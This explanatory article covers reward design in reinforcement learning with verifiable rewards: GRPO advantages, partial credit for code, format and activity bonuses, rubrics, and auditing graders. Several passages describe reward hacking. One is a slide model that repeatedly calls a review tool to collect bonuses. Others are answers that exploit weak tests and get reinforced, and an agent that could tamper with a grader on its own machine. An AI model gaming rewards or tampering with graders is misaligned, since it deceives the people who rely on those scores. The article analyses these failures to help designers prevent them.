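For some goals, a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses such a program, called a *verifier* or *grader*, as the reward function. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026). For a programming task, the grader runs the model's code on a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes them all.

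### Why eight wrong answers teach nothing

A popular learning algorithm for this purpose is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

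If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so no answer has an advantage over the others. The standard deviation is also 0, and programmers set the advantages to 0 to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the model. The reward also has no effect when all eight answers are correct, for the same reason.

If each answer passes with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*. The table shows this probability for groups of eight answers.

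| Pass rate | At least one success | Both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 33.7% |

At a pass rate of 1%, the model would have to write 284 answers to have the same chance of at least one success as it has with eight answers at a pass rate of 30%.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common in practice. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a pass-or-fail reward, and typically 60% to 70% of its groups were of this kind. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, such as drawing new groups, skipping prompts that will probably be uninformative, and basing the advantages on how uncertain the model was about each token. Skipping prompts saves computing time, but the model then trains mainly on problems it can already solve some of the time.

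### Does partial credit help?

A designer can also make the reward more informative by giving credit for partly correct answers. The usual trade-off between sparse and dense rewards applies, and the experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results about which is better.

The clearest case for partial credit comes from a model that generates videos instead of text. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a version of GRPO to train the model to draw solutions to puzzles. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 steps. On FlowFree, where the model must connect pairs of coloured dots without crossing paths, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Partial credit, used in the main training run, helped only on FlowFree, where success was rare: the model reached 7.9% there and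 72.2% on mazes.

How partial credit is calculated also matters. For mazes, Zhu and colleagues multiplied a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for avoiding the walls. A straight line through the walls therefore receives little reward, whereas it could have received about half the maximum if they had averaged the two scores.

For code, the obvious way to give partial credit is to reward the share of tests that a program passes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with a pass-or-fail reward, keeping all other settings the same. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models solved with one attempt and with 16. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

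| Model and algorithm | One attempt: pass or fail | One attempt: partial credit | 16 attempts: pass or fail | 16 attempts: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made no reliable difference with one attempt and was slightly worse with 16 attempts in all four comparisons. The gaps are small, since two percentage points are about eight of the 403 test problems. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did using partial credit for the first third of training and pass-or-fail rewards afterwards.

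The partial-credit reward was dense, and 77.5% of the groups whose scores differed at all contained at least three different scores. But the scores often favoured the wrong programs. In one problem, the program must calculate, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others. One answer multiplied everything together and then divided, which passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time. Another used a better approach but contained a mistake and passed fewer tests. GRPO therefore made the first answer more likely and the second less likely, even though the first approach was too slow to pass every test and the second answer could be fixed.

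Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 problems for which no answer in the group passed every test. In 225 of them, at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage. A language model classified programs as nearly correct by comparing them with a single reference solution, so it may have misclassified some good programs that used a different approach.

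Rewarding the share of tests passed can also favor an approach that never produces a working program. Suppose one approach always passes 90% of the tests, and another passes all of them half the time and none otherwise. The first earns an average reward of 0.9 and the second 0.5, although only the second ever produces a working program. Staged rewards can be worse. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, with the remaining 0.4 depending on the tests. If a serious attempt either passes every test or crashes, and succeeds less than half the time, its expected reward is below 0.6, so the model would do better by printing a single word.

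### Which tests deserve the credit?

Wang and colleagues blame easy tests for part of the problem. For 53% of the programming problems in one dataset, a model passed more than nine tenths of the tests over 80% of the time before any training. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones. A program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.9. One that passes both hard tests and 13 easy ones scores only 0.75, even though it may contain the idea the model needs to learn.

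Their method gives less weight to tests that most answers pass and to tests similar in difficulty to many others. It also adds a separate reward for passing every test. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks when the model could revise its code up to three times.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.6 | 29.4 |
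| Tests reweighted by difficulty only | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| Tests reweighted by difficulty and number | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus a reward for passing everything | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The full method beat pass-or-fail rewards by much less when the model had only one attempt, with an average gain of 1.3 points over six benchmarks. The weights also change as the model improves, so a designer can't compare returns from different stages of training and has to track the share of problems solved instead.

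Giving partial credit for longer tasks requires a way to compare one task with another. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program's history. The reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20, however many checks a task has, because the researchers had tried to make each check represent a similar amount of work. Passing 10 of 20 checks therefore earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1.

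As a result, the agent earns only 0.2 for completing the median task, which has four checks, less than it gets for half-finishing a large one. The agent can't choose its tasks, so it can't avoid small ones, but large tasks have more influence on what it learns. The last check also earns the same 0.05 as the first, with no bonus for finishing, although the benchmark counts only completed tasks.

The model's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0% at its best checkpoint. In an earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward, the score rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%. However, the two runs also used different training tasks, starting models and training methods, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment isolates the effect of the reward.

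The effect of partial credit can also depend on the model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. Partial credit was the share of paragraphs in the right place. Rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as partial credit for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but much worse for Qwen2.5-7B. Xiao and colleagues tentatively attribute Qwen's worse result to unstable training when successes are rare. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a model that guessed would almost never earn the strict reward.

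Even this simple score can misjudge progress. If the model moves the first of eight paragraphs to the end and keeps the rest in sequence, every paragraph is in the wrong place and the reward is 0. Before choosing partial credit, a designer can rank a few incomplete answers by how much work each would need to fix. If the scores rank them differently, a pass-or-fail reward with easier problems may be better.

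### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process reward* scores the steps along the way, such as each line of a mathematical argument. DeepSeek's researchers argued against process rewards in their January 2025 report on R1, a model that learned to reason largely from outcome rewards. They wrote that steps are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and that the agent can learn to exploit the mistakes of a model trained to score them.

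Later results support the third concern. Wang and colleagues tested a learned model that scores code without running it. When the agent had a single attempt, training with this scorer led to results 0.9 points lower on average than training with a pass-or-fail reward. When the agent could revise its code, training with the scorer collapsed. Their own method also rewards each revision, but it uses the tests to do so, and training remained stable. The problem may therefore be the learned scorer rather than rewarding intermediate attempts. However, they tested only one such scorer, and each attempt was a complete program that the tests could run, whereas tests can't run a line of reasoning.

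A designer can also let the learning algorithm determine which steps helped, instead of defining what a good step is. Yang and colleagues call their reward a "dense process reward", but the agent receives it only at the end of a run. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the final score from an unfinished run. The algorithm compares the actual score with the critic's prediction at each point and makes an action more likely if the run went better than predicted after it. When Yang and colleagues tried GRPO instead, the model solved 46 of the 89 benchmark tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps.

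The choice also depends on the goal. If a user wants only a number, the reasoning is a means to it, and rewarding particular steps repeats the mistake of rewarding a robot for how it reaches the goal. If the user wants a proof, the steps are part of the answer, and an outcome reward that checks only the last line misses most of the task.

### Small rewards for format, length and activity

Designers often add small rewards for things that don't matter in themselves, such as putting the answer in a box where the grader can find it. Under GRPO, these rewards can have a large effect however small they are. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but four of them earn 0.1 for the correct format. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are 1 and −1. A group with four correct and four wrong answers has the same advantages. On a prompt that the model can't solve,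 the format bonus therefore counts as much as correctness would, and lowering it to 0.01 doesn't change the advantages.

Making the format a condition for earning any other reward is safer. Xiao and colleagues give 0 to any answer that doesn't list each missing paragraph once, so correct formatting alone earns no reward. Another option is to divide by a constant instead of the standard deviation, which keeps small rewards small. When Wang and colleagues did this, their model solved 40.4% of the Codeforces problems, compared with 38.1% with the standard deviation.

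In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) describe a training run that failed completely because of a bonus for activity. They trained a model to make slide presentations with 14 tools. The model earned a reward for each improvement in the quality of the slides, plus 0.01 for every successful tool call. One tool, which reviews the slides, always succeeds, even when there are no slides. After 1,000 training steps, the model used all 35 of its turns to call this tool, so it collected 0.35 in bonuses and made no slides.

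Kumar and Arunachalam describe the reward for improvements as potential-based shaping, but the bonus for tool calls is a separate term that the method's guarantee doesn't cover.

A finished presentation would still have earned more than 0.35, but trying to make one was risky because each failed call subtracted 1 point during training. If a new slide improves quality by 0.1, creating it is better for the model's next turn than reviewing nothing only if the model succeeds more than 91% of the time. The researchers also blame the small groups of two answers and the lack of a penalty for moving far from the original model.

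The average training reward rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1 during this run. The model from step 200 completed 95.8% of presentations and the one from step 300 completed none, so anyone judging by reward alone would have kept the wrong model.

If users pay for each token or have to wait, the task reward should include a length penalty, set at a level they would accept. Otherwise, a long answer may be a symptom of a problem that a length penalty wouldn't fix. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarise its own history failed, so it repeated finished work and its average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

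When brevity is a goal, the form of the penalty matters. If each attempt subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a model that expects to fail does best by giving up after the first. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the reward for passing every test by a factor below 1 for each attempt, so using fewer attempts raises the reward only if the model succeeds.

### Rubrics for goals that no program can check

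For goals that a test suite can't check, such as making a presentation persuasive, designers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a score for each. They can have a language model judge the criteria that a program can't check. A rubric is a reward function with adjustable weights, so the checks for any other weighted sum also apply to it.

Kumar and Arunachalam score presentations on six components. Programs check the structure, rendering and content, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the design from both the code and pictures of the slides. For the sixth component, a language model is given only the slides and predicts the topic, audience, length and themes the user requested. Closer predictions earn higher scores. This rewards clear communication, although the model making the slides could also score well by copying the request onto the first slide.

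The rubric's content component makes up 20% of the total score, and a quarter of that measures how well the slides match the agent's research. A presentation with invented figures therefore loses at most 5% of the total for not matching its sources. Design makes up 30%, so a modest improvement in appearance can offset this loss, a tradeoff that few people who commission a financial report would accept.

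The designer can prevent such exchanges by rewarding an answer only if it meets the essential criteria, and using weights only for the rest. If factual accuracy is essential, the judge also needs the sources, because it can't reliably spot invented figures from the slides alone.

Training raised a small model's rubric score from 0.544 to 0.724, which is 91% of Claude Opus 4.6's score. The researchers used the same rubric for training and evaluation and reported no human ratings. The number of completed presentations also rose from 34 to 46 out of 48, and this improvement is easier to trust than the difference in quality.

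### When the grader is wrong

A grader can reject good answers or accept bad ones. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark is used for evaluation, but training a model with such tests would penalise it for correct solutions.

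Yang and colleagues found similar problems in their training tasks. In the main pass of their audit, a language model accepted 5,902 of 15,000 tasks, judged 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. Reasons for rejection included requirements missing from the instructions, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution and checks too weak to show that the agent had done the task. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for 6,875 tasks and audited them again. The grader still runs on a machine that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering.

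On hard prompts, accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one. Suppose the grader rejects the only correct answer in a group of eight. All the rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader accepts one that exploits a weak test, that answer has an advantage of 2.65, and training makes it more likely. The model may then find the same exploit more often, which reinforces it further.

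Better hyperparameters would only help the model learn the exploit sooner. A designer should therefore test the grader before tuning anything, by comparing its verdicts with people's:

1. Collect answers from the model before training, and add some from a stronger model and some that deliberately try to fool the grader. Set aside the deliberate attempts when estimating error rates.
2. Choose 100 answers that the grader accepted and 100 that it rejected. Have two people judge whether each answer does the task, without seeing the grader's verdict. If the two often disagree with each other, the goal needs a clearer definition first.
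3. Calculate the two error rates separately. If 95% of answers are wrong, a grader that rejects everything agrees with people 95% of the time.
4. Convert the rates to the full set of answers. Suppose people reject 12 of the 100 accepted answers and accept 5 of the 100 rejected ones, and the grader accepts 10% of all answers. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 answers.

| Grader's verdict | Answers | Correct according to people | Wrong according to people |
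|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Reject | 900 | 45 | 855 |

An error rate of 5% among rejected answers sounds low, but this grader misses 45 of 133 correct answers, or about a third.

For rubrics and partial credit, people should also compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers in the same group. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can summarise how often the grader's rankings match people's rankings.

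If people find no bad answers among 100 accepted ones, the true rate of bad answers could still be about 3%, and training can make a rare exploit common. The designer should repeat the check on new answers during training, especially after a sudden rise in reward. If the grader needs fixing, the designer should rescore saved answers from each model with the corrected grader before choosing between hyperparameters.
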